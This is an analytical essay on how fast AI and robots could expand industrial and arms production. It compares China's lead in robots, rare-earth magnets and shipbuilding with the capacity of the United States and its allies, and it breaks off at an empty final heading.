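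Davidson and Hadshar's other method is to estimate how long a robot would take to earn back its cost. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times as many hours and was twice as productive per hour would earn $240,000 a year, so a $100,000 robot would pay for itself in five months. They lengthen this to between one and two years because robots would need new factories, which are expensive to build quickly, then shorten it because AI would replace expensive engineers and managers. They trust this method less than their first. It also relies on today's wages, which would fall once robots were plentiful.

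Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder and a colleague with suggesting the first method, so the agreement with Binder's result is weaker support than an independent match would be. They also call the note rough, and in one place they expect early doublings to take "a few years" rather than about one year.

Davidson and Hadshar expect growth to speed up as robots get cheaper to make. Judging by cost trends in other industries, the number of robots might have to double one to five times before the doubling time halves. In the final stage, tiny machines would build things almost atom by atom. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks, which they take as evidence that complex machines might too. But animals can reproduce without building power grids or steel mills. In the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder designs a lightweight solar power system that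 relies on technology not yet in mass production, and finds that it could double in ten days to a month. He expects robots and computer chips to be harder to speed up because their supply chains are much longer.

### Robot build-ups in AI scenarios

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, describes a much quicker start. In it, AI far beyond human ability arrives at the end of 2027. The United States and China then set up special economic zones without the usual regulations, where AI directs human workers through phones and augmented-reality glasses. By the end of 2028, the zones make a million robots a month. Some of the new capacity goes to weapons, but most goes to building more factories. By 2029, both countries have new missile interceptors and swarms of insect-sized drones.

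A million robots a month is 12 million a year, more than the 5 to 10 million humanoids a year that Denain and Rivière find plausible three years after a surge in demand. Denain and Rivière assume that humans run the expansion, which explains much of the gap. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that a million superintelligent AIs would convert factories about five times faster than governments did in the Second World War, and they call this a guess.

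In *AI 2027*, the robot economy would double in about a year on its own, and faster while it can buy supplies from the human economy. One argument for this is that a car factory makes its own weight in cars in less than a year. Tesla's Shanghai plant probably weighs well under a million tons and makes about 1.5 million tons of cars a year. But the comparison leaves out the steel mills and parts makers that supply the plant, and cars can't build factories. *AI 2027* also refers readers to Forethought's estimate, so it adds little evidence independent of that estimate.

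The same group, the AI Futures Project, later wrote a slower scenario, *AI 2040*, which it presents as a recommendation and not a prediction. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. The economy still roughly doubles every year, according to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. In the group's view, then, halting the race to superintelligence would not prevent an industrial explosion.

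### What would delay the growth

A reader who shared Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), commented that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. Binder's model assumes full automation. He argues in *The AI Industrial Explosion* that economists who predict slow growth are in effect predicting that full automation won't happen.

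In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra of the AI evaluator METR and the journalist Timothy B. Lee debate when AI and robots could maintain and expand themselves without human help. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not to happen within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10 percent chance within 20 years, and his median estimate is 50 years. He points to sidewalk delivery robots, which seemed ready to spread everywhere when he wrote about them six years earlier but still have not.

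Lee also argues that robot hands are less sensitive than human ones, and that much industrial knowledge exists only in the heads of experienced workers. He thinks that if everyone in the chip industry vanished, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart its plants. Cotra replies that robots mainly lack good enough AI. She argues that companies will train AI on factory work because it is profitable, and that more capable systems could learn whatever the training doesn't cover by trial and error.

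Robots could expand military production even while some tasks still required people. Binder calculates that if humans still had to do one task in 20, output could grow 20-fold before the economy ran short of workers, because people freed from the other 19 tasks could do the remaining one. If output doubled every year, it would grow 20-fold in a little over four years. He expects AI to have automated the last tasks by then.

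The calculation assumes that people can move to wherever the work is. Lee objects that a mine in Chile may need someone on site for the 1 percent of the job its robots can't do, and that many other workplaces would need people for the same reason. He thinks an economy run by AI would need tens of millions of human workers. A large country could supply that many, but a small one with a mostly robotic workforce might not, which weakens Binder's claim that population would stop mattering.

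Slow adoption would also mainly cause delay. Binder considers a delay of a few years minor because nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. That may be true for forecasting, but a few years could decide a contest between two countries if only one of them adopts robots quickly.

He gives a similar answer on regulation. A country that banned the robots would lose the profits and fall behind rivals that allowed them, so he thinks some country would always go ahead. That is a good reason to doubt a worldwide ban would last. But rules that applied to every new plant would slow each doubling as well as delay the start, because each doubling requires more plants.

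### What would make each doubling slower

The wait for each new plant matters more as growth gets faster. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder uses a one-product economy to show why. If output becomes working capital only after a delay of τ years, growth falls from a rate of a to the g that solves

g = a × e^(−gτ).

An economy that would double every year without delays behaves as follows.

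| Average delay | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| none | 1.0 year |
| 6 months | 1.3 years |
| 1 year | 1.6 years |
| 2 years | 2.0 years |
| 4 years | 2.7 years |

Making factories more productive speeds up growth less when delays are long. Doubling every factory's productivity would halve the doubling time if there were no delay, but with a two-year delay the doubling time falls only from 2.0 years to 1.4.

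Binder assumes that AI eliminates all the time spent on regulation and that construction matches the fastest times on record. Robots copying a proven factory might come close to this, but a plant with a new process can take far longer to start working, as the Mesquite shell plant did. The delay in the formula is an average over all the capital a plant needs. Materials arrive throughout construction, so a plant that takes a year to build has an average delay of about six months.

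Energy would probably slow growth more than metals would. Mining makes up only about 1 percent of output, and Binder estimates that poorer metal ores would lower the growth rate from 0.79 a year to about 0.77. Oil is scarcer, and building enough capital to quadruple the economy would use up most of the world's reserves. Coal would last much longer, but burning it on that scale would be catastrophic for the climate. With plants running around the clock and no construction delays, the doubling time would rise from 0.9 years to 1.4 on nuclear power, or to 1.5 on solar power with four hours of battery storage. Both figures rely on projected 2030 costs. The solar figure is too optimistic, because Binder has since agreed with a reader that four hours of storage is not nearly enough.

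His model also treats the economy as closed, yet assumes that it can get every mineral it needs. A country at war might be unable to get some of them. For example, many robot motors use magnets containing dysprosium, which comes mainly from southern China and Myanmar. Motors without such magnets exist, but they perform worse.

Robots that broke down often would lower the growth rate too, because the economy would have to keep replacing them. A $30,000 robot that lasts five years costs $6,000 a year, while one that lasts six months costs $60,000 a year. In a comparable case of Binder's, where robots and computing cost ten times as much, the doubling time rises from 1.2 years to 2.1.

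It is harder to judge how much chips would limit growth. Readers of *The AI Industrial Explosion* suggested that advanced chip plants, which are complex and slow to build, could become the main bottleneck. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital needed, so the economy could expand chip production early to make up for the delays, but he had not studied the question in detail. The result also depends on how much computing an artificial worker needs, and his model uses a middle estimate from a range that spans a factor of 10,000. He accepts that costs a thousand times higher could slow growth considerably, although he expects them to fall.

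### Weapons are not average products

Weapons output might not double every year even if the whole economy did. The production tables cover about 400 industries, but the figures for capital use cover only about 70 broad groups. Binder gives every industry the average for its group, so an explosives plant would count as an ordinary chemical plant. The data therefore leave out the safety distances, testing and single suppliers that make it slow to expand production of explosives and rocket motors.

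Explosives and rocket motors are too small a part of the economy to affect its overall growth much, but they could still limit how fast an arsenal grows. In Denain and Rivière's comparison, shell output after 2022 grew far more slowly than American tank output in the Second World War. An automated economy could build many explosives plants at once, and weapons output might then grow as fast as everything else, but only after the first of those plants had been built and tested. During that delay, a rival with less industry but a working supply of explosives and rocket motors could be better armed.

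## How far ahead is China in robots and factories?

If two countries' industries grow at the same rate, the one that starts larger keeps its proportional lead, and China would start well ahead. Its factories installed 354,000 industrial robots in 2025, according to *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* by the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade body. That was 59 percent of the world total and about nine times the American number. IFR counts programmable machines, usually arms, that do factory work such as welding or handling. A year earlier, its *China Tops World Record of 2 Million Factory Robots* (2025) had put China at 295,000 installations, or 54 percent of the world total.

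The 2024 figures below come from Müller (2025), in *World Robotics 2025*. The figures for robots per worker come from Evertiq's *Bara fyra länder har mer robotiserad industri än Sverige* (2026), which reports IFR's latest release. The robot stocks for the United States, South Korea and Germany are calculated from their shares of the world total.

| | Installed in 2024 | Installed in 2025 | In use, 2024 | Robots per 10,000 factory workers, 2025 |
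|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 295,000 | 354,000 | 2,027,000 | 193 |
| United States | 34,200 | 38,500 | 392,000 | 323 |
| Japan | 44,500 | 36,200 | 451,000 | 452 |
| South Korea | 30,600 | 30,000 | 392,000 | 1,066 |
| Germany | 27,000 | under 25,000 | 280,000 | 469 |

### Why the rankings differ

China installs about nine times as many new robots as the United States and has about five times as many already at work. The gap in working robots is smaller because American factories have been buying robots for decades, while China bought most of its robots recently. China's stock doubled between 2021 and 2024.

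China ranks only 19th in the world in robots per worker, which the IFR calls robot density. It has a huge number of factory workers, many of them far from the automated plants on the coast. South Korea leads because car and electronics makers, the heaviest users of robots, dominate its industry.

IFR has also sharply revised China's robot density. Müller put it at 567 robots per 10,000 workers in 2024, ahead of Germany and Japan, but in April 2026 IFR restated the figure for that year as 166. IFR counted the same number of robots but far more workers. With two million robots, the old density implies about 36 million factory workers and the new one 122 million. IFR now uses employment data from China's national economic census, according to Interempresas' *La densidad de robots es mayor en Corea del Sur, Singapur y Alemania*. Older articles that describe Chinese factories as more automated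 than German ones rely on the old figure.

South Korea's robot density fell from 1,220 to 1,066 in a year, probably also because the data were revised. If its workforce had stayed constant, the country would have had to scrap about 80,000 robots in 2025 for density to fall that much.

The total number of robots matters more for arms production than density does, because a state fights with everything its factories make. Density shows how much of the work people still do. Because China's density is low, a war would force it to choose between using people as soldiers or as factory workers more often than its robot count suggests, but it also has more work left to automate. China would need about 3.9 million robots to match the current American density. At the 2025 installation rate, it would reach that number in about four and a half years if no existing robots wore out. Jeff Burnstein, head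 of the American automation trade group A3, told The Robot Report that China was likely to advance quickly.

Robot growth, even in China, is far slower than the yearly doubling that Binder expects from a fully automated economy. The world's stock of industrial robots grew by 9 percent in 2025, a doubling time of eight years. China's grew by roughly 16 percent, which would double it in four and a half years. IFR expects Chinese installations to grow by only 5 to 10 percent a year until 2029. Production is rising faster, though some of the robots are exported. Chinese factories made 34.6 percent more industrial robots in August 2026 than a year earlier, according to official figures in 环球网's *新安装量达35.4万台，中国保持全球最大工业机器人市场的地位* (2026).

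### Where the robots work and who makes them

China's lead is widest in the industries that a robot or drone maker would draw on. Its electrical and electronics firms installed 96,400 robots in 2025 and its metal and machinery firms installed 78,700, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026). In the United States, each of those industries installed about 3,000, according to IFR. The gap is smaller in car making, where American firms buy the most robots, with 78,900 installed in China and 13,500 in the United States.

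The number of robots a country installs doesn't measure its ability to build them. Japan installs a tenth as many as China, yet IFR describes it as the world's predominant robot manufacturer. In 2025 Chinese brands supplied 195,000 robots to their home market, equal to about a third of all robots installed worldwide. Their share of that market fell from 57 percent to 55 percent because foreign suppliers' sales grew faster. The jump in car-industry orders in 2025 may explain part of the fall, since in 2024 Chinese makers had 90 percent of sales to metal and machinery firms but only 31 percent of sales to carmakers. Some foreign-brand robots come from plants inside China, which Beijing could presumably keep running in a war for as long as it had the parts.

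### How dark are the dark factories?

A "dark factory" is a plant with so few people that it could run with the lights off. The best-known example is a smartphone plant that the electronics company Xiaomi opened in Changping, Beijing, in 2024. BGR's *Xiaomi's Dark Robot Factory Can Make A Phone Every Second Without People* describes it as having no human workers on site.

The better-supported account is that Xiaomi's phone factory is mostly, not fully, automated. SlashGear's *How Xiaomi's Dark Factory Robots Can Pump Out A Phone* reports that 81 percent of the line is automated, that people still supervise and maintain it, and that it makes 10 million phones a year. If the line runs day and night, that is about one phone every three seconds, not every second. Xiaomi's founder, Lei Jun, claims full automation only for "key processes", according to VnExpress' *No lights, no workers*. The 81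 percent figure and Lei's claim can both be right, because Xiaomi decides which processes count as key. Neither shows how many people the factory employs, which a planner short of workers would want to know.

Xiaomi's car plant in Beijing has more than 700 robots and finishes a car every 76 seconds. Large car plants elsewhere also finish about one a minute, and they employ thousands of people.

Chinese firms have promised dark factories before. About ten years ago MIT Technology Review visited Cambridge Industries Group, a Shanghai maker of network equipment, which planned to replace two-thirds of its 3,000 workers within a year and nearly all of them later. During the visit a robot that put stickers on boxes stopped working, and a manager complained that it was "difficult to maintain".

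Xiaomi's Changping plant shows that a Chinese company can make a small electronic product by the million with little labour. The plant makes as many phones a year as the number of drones Ukraine's president says his country makes. But Xiaomi designed the line around a few phone models, and the line has never handled a drone's arms, motors and propellers.

### Steel, batteries, magnets and drones

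Robots are one part of a much larger industrial base. The figures below from the World Bank, the World Steel Association and the International Energy Agency are firmer than those for machine tools and drones, which are industry estimates.

| | China's share of world output |
|---|---|
| Manufacturing value added (2023) | about 28% |
| Crude steel (2024) | 53% |
| Machine tools, by value | about a third |
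| Lithium-ion batteries (2024) | over 75% |
| Rare-earth permanent magnets (2024) | 94% |
| Small civilian drones | 70% or more |

China's manufacturing value added roughly equals that of the United States, Japan, Germany and South Korea combined. Value added is what manufacturers earn above the cost of their inputs, so expensive goods such as medicines and jet engines count heavily. China's share is higher when output is measured in physical quantities, which matter more for replacing losses.

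China's high share of world production of a material matters only if other countries would run short of it. China made about 1,005 million tonnes of steel in 2024 and the United States made 80 million, but ten million artillery shells, at 50 kg of steel each, would use less than 1 percent of the American total. China's lead in steel would therefore help it little in a contest to make shells, though it matters much more in shipbuilding. The world uses far less magnet material than steel by weight, but China's high share of magnet production matters because nearly every drone motor and robot joint contains magnets, and few plants outside China make them.

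Small motors are harder to count, but Ukraine's dependence on Chinese ones suggests that China also makes a large share of them. Chinese battery output was 57.2 percent higher in August 2026 than a year earlier.

### Export controls on drone parts and rare earths

China has used some of these shares as leverage. In September 2023 it began requiring export licences for longer-range drones and for parts such as certain engines, infrared cameras and radio equipment. It also banned the export of any civilian drone for military use. Many parts still reach both armies in Ukraine, often through intermediaries.

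Sanctions on a single firm can hurt more. In October 2024 Beijing barred Chinese companies from supplying Skydio, the largest American drone maker, which had sold drones to Taiwan's fire service. Skydio depended on Chinese batteries and had to ration them to one per drone for several months.

In April 2025 China extended export licensing to seven rare-earth metals and the magnets that contain them. Two of the metals, samarium and dysprosium, help magnets keep their strength in the heat of a jet engine or a missile. In August the Wall Street Journal reported that one supplier of drone parts to the US military had delayed orders by up to two months while it looked for magnets from elsewhere. In October Beijing announced much wider rules, under which foreign militaries would in principle get no licences. In November it suspended these rules for a year in a truce with Washington, but kept the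 April controls.

Like a shortage of stored missiles, these controls do the most harm at the start. A new magnet plant takes years to build, but each weapon needs so little magnet material that an arms maker could afford to store a year's supply. Each round of controls also gives other governments a reason to pay for mines and plants that could not compete with China's prices. The threat is therefore strongest against unprepared buyers, who in 2025 included much of the Western arms industry.

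### What China builds for its own forces

China does not publish how many weapons it makes. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), which tracks arms companies, estimated that eight large Chinese firms earned about $88 billion from arms in 2024, compared with $334 billion for 39 American firms. Revenue understates Chinese output because wages and prices are lower in China, but these figures give no sign that China outproduces the United States in weapons as heavily as it does in civilian goods.

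Western analysts think China builds 100 or more J-20 stealth fighters a year. Lockheed Martin delivered 191 F-35s in 2025, including those for foreign customers. A US Air Force general said in 2022 that China was acquiring new equipment five to six times as fast as the United States. Writers often repeat this figure, but the general did not explain how it was calculated.

China's larger advantage would be latent military power, the resources it could turn into weapons later. Its mobilisation law allows the state to requisition civilian goods and direct companies to make military goods, and its forces already use civilian ferries in landing exercises. The Five-Year Plan for 2026 to 2030 would enlarge this reserve. IFR's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026) says the plan puts robotics at the centre of industry and steers AI research towards physical uses. Xinhua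 also lists technological self-reliance and the modernisation of older industries among its aims. The stated aims are mostly economic, but a plant that makes motors, batteries or robot arms can also serve the military. The American trade group A3 is still asking lawmakers for a national robotics strategy.

### Where China is weaker

China's most expensive dependence is on foreign chips. It imported about $386 billion worth in 2024, more than it spent on foreign crude oil, although it re-exported many of them inside phones and computers. This may matter little for drones and missiles, because most of their electronics use older types of chip that China makes in large numbers. Advanced AI chips are a bigger problem, because American and allied export controls limit China's access to them and to the machines that make them. If AI is to run the factories, China could have too little computing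 power to control all its robots.

China buys many of its most precise machine tools from Germany and Japan. Losing those suppliers would make it slower to build new plants for aircraft engines and precision gears, though the machines it already has would keep running.

China imports more than 70 percent of its oil and over 80 percent of its soybeans, which it feeds to pigs and poultry. A blockade would hurt, but slowly, because Chinese factories run mainly on electricity, most of it from domestic coal, and the government keeps large reserves of oil and grain. Trucks, ships, aircraft and chemical plants would run short of oil first, and the armed forces would compete with them for the same supply.

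Corruption has damaged China's arms industry. In 2024 the Communist Party expelled Li Shangfu, a former defence minister who had earlier run weapons procurement, for taking bribes. Bloomberg reported that year that American intelligence had found Chinese missiles filled with water instead of fuel, a claim that some analysts doubt. The financial effect is better documented. SIPRI found that arms revenue at the Chinese firms it tracks fell by 10 percent in 2024, as corruption cases led officials to postpone or cancel contracts. The purges may eventually improve quality. Corruption narrows China's lead by an unknown amount, because American arms makers have their own failures, such as the Mesquite shell plant.

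The largest uncertainty is how readily China could convert civilian factories to weapons production. Electronics, car and metalworking firms installed 72 percent of China's new robots in 2025, and their plants are well suited to making airframes, circuit boards, motors and casings. China could probably make more small drones than any other country within months of deciding to. Its output of interceptors and long-range missiles would depend much more on the specialised plants that make explosives, rocket motors and seekers.

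## Can the United States and its allies offset China's lead in shipbuilding and arms production?

The United States trails China further in shipbuilding than in almost any other large industry. In 2025, Chinese yards built more than 53 percent of the world's commercial ships by tonnage and American yards built effectively none, according to *Charting a New Course*, a CSIS researcher's testimony to Congress (Funaiole 2026). South Korea and Japan, both American allies, together built 38 percent, so the alliance has large shipyards, but almost none of them are in the United States.

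### The claim that China can build 232 times as much

The often-repeated figure that China has 232 times the shipbuilding capacity of the United States comes from a US naval intelligence slide that appeared online in July 2023. *Alarming Navy Intel Slide Warns Of China’s 200 Times Greater Shipbuilding Capacity* (Trevithick, 2023) reports that the slide put China's capacity at 23.25 million gross tons and that of the United States at less than 100,000.

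Gross tonnage measures a ship's enclosed volume, so a container ship that is mostly empty space counts for far more than a destroyer packed with machinery. The ratio compares a country that builds merchant ships for the whole world with one that builds hardly any, and is a poor measure of warship production. A Navy spokesperson told Trevithick that the slide drew on public sources and was "not intended as a deep-dive" into Chinese commercial shipbuilding. It is also unclear how much American commercial capacity the slide included.

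The ratio of Chinese to American commercial shipbuilding output is also unstable. In 2024, American yards built 0.11 percent of the world's commercial tonnage and Chinese yards built more than half, over 450 times as much. The 2025 ratio is not meaningful because American output was close to zero.

Fleet tonnage is a better guide to the naval contest. According to *Ship Wars*, a CSIS report by Funaiole, Hart and Powers-Riggs (2025), the US Navy's lead over China's fell from about 4 million tons in 2010 to less than 1.6 million by early 2025. At that pace, China would need about another ten years to catch up. China cannot be building warships 232 times as fast as the United States, because it would have overtaken the US Navy long ago.

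### How merchant ships help pay for warships

Funaiole and colleagues sorted the 307 Chinese shipyards active between 2019 and 2024 into four tiers by how closely each is tied to the military. CSSC in the table is the China State Shipbuilding Corporation, a state-owned group that built more commercial tonnage in 2024 than the United States has built since the Second World War.

| Tier | Type of yard | Yards | Commercial output (million gross tons) | Share of Chinese output | Share for foreign buyers |
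|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | CSSC yards that build warships | 12 | 28.1 | 17% | 75% |
| 2 | other CSSC yards | 23 | 37.5 | 23% | 76% |
| 3 | yards of other state firms | 46 | 39.3 | 24% | 58% |
| 4 | private or foreign-owned yards | 226 | 59.3 | 36% | 71% |

The 12 tier 1 yards build virtually all of China's modern warships. CSIS found no direct evidence of naval work at the tier 2 yards, but they have the same owner and could lend staff to the naval yards or build ship sections for them.

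A shipyard must pay for its docks, cranes and engineers however many ships it builds. In an illustrative case where these cost $1 billion a year, the navy has to cover the whole amount if the yard builds only warships, but about $250 million if merchant ships make up three-quarters of the work. China State Shipbuilding Corporation (CSSC) earned 23 percent of its revenue from defence in 2023, compared with an average of 56 percent for large arms companies.

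Funaiole and colleagues estimate that CSSC earned at least $66 billion from ship exports between 2019 and 2024. They multiplied China's total of $165 billion by CSSC's share of output, roughly 40 percent. Nobody outside the company can trace how much of this reached the naval yards, so the claim that exports subsidize them is an inference, though a reasonable one. CSSC is spending $2.6 billion to move one of its main naval yards to Changxing Island, near Shanghai, and another $2.3 billion on a base in Guangzhou.

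Naval orders also help commercial shipbuilding. An aircraft carrier gives a yard about as much work as ten supertankers, and after the 2008 financial crisis naval contracts kept Chinese yards busy while foreign competitors shrank or closed. Foreign technology helped too, with Chinese factories building at least 528 engines for the navy under licence from two European firms between 2001 and 2022.

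Many customers of Chinese shipyards come from countries that worry about China's navy. Taiwanese companies bought 17 ships from tier 1 yards in six years, including from yards that build vessels suited to landing troops on Taiwan. They got good ships at low prices. Chinese yards charge nearly 10 percent less than other major builders for intermediate-size container ships, according to the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. For the largest product tankers, the gap is about 14 percent.

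### What the yards could do in a war

China had 351 warships and large support ships in 2022, and the United States had 294. The US Navy expects China to have about 425 by 2030, and a 2023 Navy slide projected 475 by 2035, against 305 to 317 American ships. These counts overstate China's strength because many of its ships are small. In 2024 its surface ships carried half as many vertical launch cells (the tubes that hold most of a warship's missiles) as American ones, up from a quarter as many in 2019. China's fleet is also younger. CSIS's *Unpacking China's Naval Buildup* found that about 70 percent of Chinese warships were launched after 2010, compared with 25 percent of American ones.

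In a war lasting months, repair would probably matter more than new construction, because a damaged ship can return to service much sooner than a yard can build another. China has more than 50 dry docks large enough for an aircraft carrier, according to the naval intelligence slide. American yards already struggle with peacetime repairs. GAO reported in 2024 that fewer than 40 percent of US Navy ships finished maintenance on time. In 2021, it noted that the Navy had not had to repair several battle-damaged ships in quick succession since the Second World War.

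Replacing sunk warships is much slower, even for China. Its four most productive naval yards launched at least 39 warships between 2019 and 2023, or about eight a year. At that rate, they would need five years to replace 40 lost ships of similar size, and even at triple the rate they would need 20 months. The ships would still not be ready to fight when launched. China launched its third aircraft carrier, the *Fujian*, in June 2022 and put it into service in November 2025. The American destroyer *Jack H. Lucas* took more than five years from the first cut of steel in 2018 to its commissioning.

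Much of that time goes into fitting and testing engines, radars, wiring and weapons. A yard that switched from tankers to destroyer hulls would soon have empty hulls waiting for these systems. The ships would also need trained crews and missiles.

China's huge commercial shipbuilding capacity would help most with sealift, the transport of troops, vehicles and supplies by sea, because merchant ships can do this without radars or missiles. Since 2015 China has required new civilian ships to meet military specifications. It is building more roll-on/roll-off ships, which normally carry cars but can also carry armoured vehicles, and its forces have practised landings with them. The ratio of 232 to one is therefore a poor guide to how many destroyers China could build, but a better guide to how easily it could replace lost transports, which might be its heaviest losses in an invasion of Taiwan.

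China's shipyards are obvious targets. Twelve sites on the coast and major rivers build nearly the whole navy, and the base on Changxing Island will stretch 7.7 km along the water when finished. An unfinished ship can't leave its dock when missiles approach. But attacking these yards would take long-range missiles, and the United States has few to spare after the war on Iran.

### Would uncrewed vessels change this?

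Ukraine had almost no navy left in 2022, yet its explosive uncrewed boats sank the Russian missile corvette *Ivanovets* in February 2024 and helped drive much of the Black Sea Fleet out of Sevastopol. The boats cost about $250,000 to $300,000 each. They don't need a dry dock, and any firm that moulds pleasure boats could learn to make the hulls. The United States builds almost no merchant ships, but it has a large pleasure-boat industry.

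Such boats suit a country defending itself against an invasion fleet. The landing ship that Hanwha, a South Korean group, will build for the US Navy costs $269 million. If only one boat in 50 got through and sank a ship like that, the 50 boats would have cost at most $15 million. Chinese ships are cheaper, and one hit may not sink a large one, but the defender could use many more boats per ship and still lose less money than the attacker.

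Small boats are less useful for a navy's other tasks. Ukraine's boats sailed from a nearby coast, while an American boat leaving Guam would have to travel about 2,700 km to Taiwan. Larger uncrewed ships could make that journey and don't need cabins or a crew, but they still need shipyards, engines and missiles. China can also build both kinds, probably in larger numbers, because it leads in batteries, motors and small electronics. Its Guangzhou yard has already worked on an uncrewed combat vessel and an experimental drone carrier.

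Uncrewed boats therefore help the side trying to stop ships from crossing a narrow sea, which in a war over Taiwan would be the United States and its partners. They are less useful to a country that has to keep its own supply ships moving across the Pacific.

### Korean and Japanese shipyards

Funaiole and colleagues calculate that American yards would have to increase their output almost 50-fold to win even 5 percent of the world market. Even if output doubled every year, which no American shipbuilder has come close to doing since the Second World War, that would take about five and a half years, until the early 2030s. The White House concedes in *America's Maritime Action Plan* (February 2026) that the country lacks the capacity to expand as fast as it needs to. It counts 66 American shipyards, of which only eight are actively building ships.

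The plan's main answer is a "Bridge Strategy". As the National Law Review describes it, a foreign company builds the first ships of a series in its home yard while it invests in an American yard, which then builds the rest. The strategy is modeled on a 2025 deal for 11 icebreakers. Defence Industry Europe's *U.S. and Finland agree to jointly build 11 icebreakers* reports that Finland would build four, the first due in 2028, and American yards would build the other seven.

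Ordering several ships in one contract works best for government ships. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, doubts that commercial buyers will do so unless Congress acts. The White House's maritime action plan also proposes a fee on foreign-built ships that call at American ports. The Waterways Journal's *White House releases long awaited maritime action plan* (2026) reports that the fee could raise close to $1.5 trillion.

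Earlier fees did little to move orders away from China. Chinese yards won more than 75 percent of new tonnage ordered in the second half of 2024, and their orders plunged early in 2025, when Washington announced fees on Chinese-built ships. But Funaiole and Hart found in *U.S. Policies Only Temporarily Shake China's Shipbuilding Dominance* that orders at Korean and Japanese yards stayed within their usual range. Buyers had mostly delayed orders rather than moving them to other yards. By August 2025 the Chinese share was above 80 percent. The fees took effect that October, but Washington then suspended them for a year as part of its truce with Beijing.

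Another obstacle is American law, which bars the armed forces from having ships built abroad unless the president finds that national security requires it and gives Congress 30 days' notice (Mayer Brown 2026). President Trump used this exception in August. The White House's *Rebuilding the United States Navy and America's Shipbuilding Industrial Base* (2026) allows foreign suppliers to build the first two ships in each of up to three classes: surface warships, tankers that refuel other ships at sea, and roll-on/roll-off ships. With one supplier for each class, that is at most six ships. In return, each supplier must build or buy an American yard, train American workers, license its methods and use American suppliers.

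The memorandum also forbids the Navy to alter the foreign designs without approval from the secretary of war. This restriction may matter more than the six ships. Constant design changes slowed Ford's bomber production at Willow Run, and according to the memorandum they cause much of the delay in American shipbuilding today. By September the Navy was studying frigates from Japan, South Korea and Turkey, according to *The Three Foreign Frigates Being Studied For Possible U.S. Navy Service* (Trevithick, 2026).

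Many in Congress want to stop the Navy from having ships built abroad. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee tried to remove the president's power to make exceptions (Barrett 2026, *Congress seeks to limit US Navy vessels built in foreign shipyards*). The House then passed a bill that would ban spending defence funds on Navy ships built abroad (Nam 2026, *Trump order on foreign-built US ships boosts Hanwha, but strings attached*). A Korean or Japanese company deciding whether to buy an American yard has to allow for the chance that the rules will change.

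Hanwha has gone furthest, buying the Philly Shipyard in Philadelphia for $100 million in December 2024 and later promising to spend $5 billion to raise its output from fewer than two ships a year to as many as 20. In July 2026 the yard won $2 billion of work on two missile-tracking ships (Barrett, *Hanwha Philly Shipyard awarded $2 billion to build 2 missile-tracking vessels*, 2026). South Korea has pledged $150 billion for shipbuilding cooperation with the United States (The Korea Times, *White House official stresses shipbuilding cooperation with S. Korea*, 2026).

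Hanwha received its first order for a US Navy warship almost two years after the purchase. *Hanwha bags 1st US Navy shipbuilding order* (Nam, 2026) reports that the order is for one $269 million landing ship, with options for three more, and that construction should begin in late 2027. The Navy wants 35 of these ships. Even 20 ships a year would be few by Chinese standards. The yards in the CSIS study built 4,452 merchant ships in six years, or about 20 every ten days.

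A shortage of workers may limit shipbuilding more than a shortage of money. In 2024 the US government estimated that building submarines on schedule would take another 140,000 skilled workers over ten years. Robots that could weld and fit pipes inside a cramped hull would ease this shortage. Korean yards already rely heavily on automation, but they are also short of labour and dock space, and Samsung Heavy Industries has sent some of its work to China.

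Korea and Japan are also losing ground. Their combined share of world output fell from 58 to 38 percent in a decade, and Chinese yards hold over 60 percent of outstanding orders. The OECD calculates that subsidies equalled 2.5 percent of shipbuilders' revenue in China in 2024, compared with 0.2 percent in its member countries. The United States could preserve more capacity by helping Korean and Japanese yards stay in business than it would add by spending the same money on new yards at home. But this would create fewer American jobs, which helps explain why Congress resists it.

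### Building missiles and drones together

Co-production, in which one country builds another's weapons or both share the work, seems to be a quick way to use allied factories. In November 2026 the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* cited low munitions stocks and "persistent constraints" on the American defence industry. How much co-production increases output depends on which part of the weapon is scarce.

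Mitsubishi Heavy Industries builds Patriot PAC-3 interceptors in Japan under licence. In December 2023 Japan loosened its export rules so that it could send some to the United States, and in July 2024 the two governments agreed on a sale worth about 3 billion yen ($19 million), enough for only a handful of missiles. Japan completed the transfer in November 2025.

Reuters reported in 2024 that Mitsubishi was making about 30 Patriot interceptors a year and could double that only if it got more seekers, the parts that guide the missile to its target. Boeing makes the seekers at a plant in the United States, where new production lines were not due to open until 2027. American forces fired about 30 Patriots a day in the war on Iran, so a year of Japanese output would have lasted about one day, or two if doubled.

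In January 2024 a NATO agency ordered up to 1,000 Patriot GEM-T missiles for Germany, the Netherlands, Romania and Spain, for as much as $5.5 billion. The GEM-T is an older type of Patriot, better suited to shooting down aircraft and cruise missiles than ballistic missiles. The European company MBDA and the American company Raytheon are building a factory for it at Schrobenhausen in Bavaria, where work began late in 2024. They planned to start deliveries around 2027, about three years after the order.

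This will add more capacity than the Japanese arrangement, because Europe is getting a second complete assembly line and a large order to keep it running. It will not replace PAC-3 interceptors, the type the United States needs most.

Joint production of Ukrainian drones has moved much faster. The German drone maker Quantum Systems and Ukraine's Frontline Robotics announced a joint venture in December 2025 and handed over the first drone from the venture's German production line in February 2026. They aim to make 10,000 a year for Ukraine's forces. Britain also agreed in 2025 to build the Octopus, an interceptor drone designed in Ukraine, and set a target of thousands a month.

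Both projects are small compared with Ukrainian industry, which built more than 10,000 drones a day in 2025 and up to 1,000 interceptors a day early in 2026. They are useful because Russia can't bomb a factory in Germany or Britain without attacking NATO, and because European engineers learn from designs already used in combat. A partner can copy a drone assembly line in months because the parts are cheap and easy to replace. But the shortages of seekers and rocket motors that slow one missile assembly line would also slow a second.

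### Adding up the alliance

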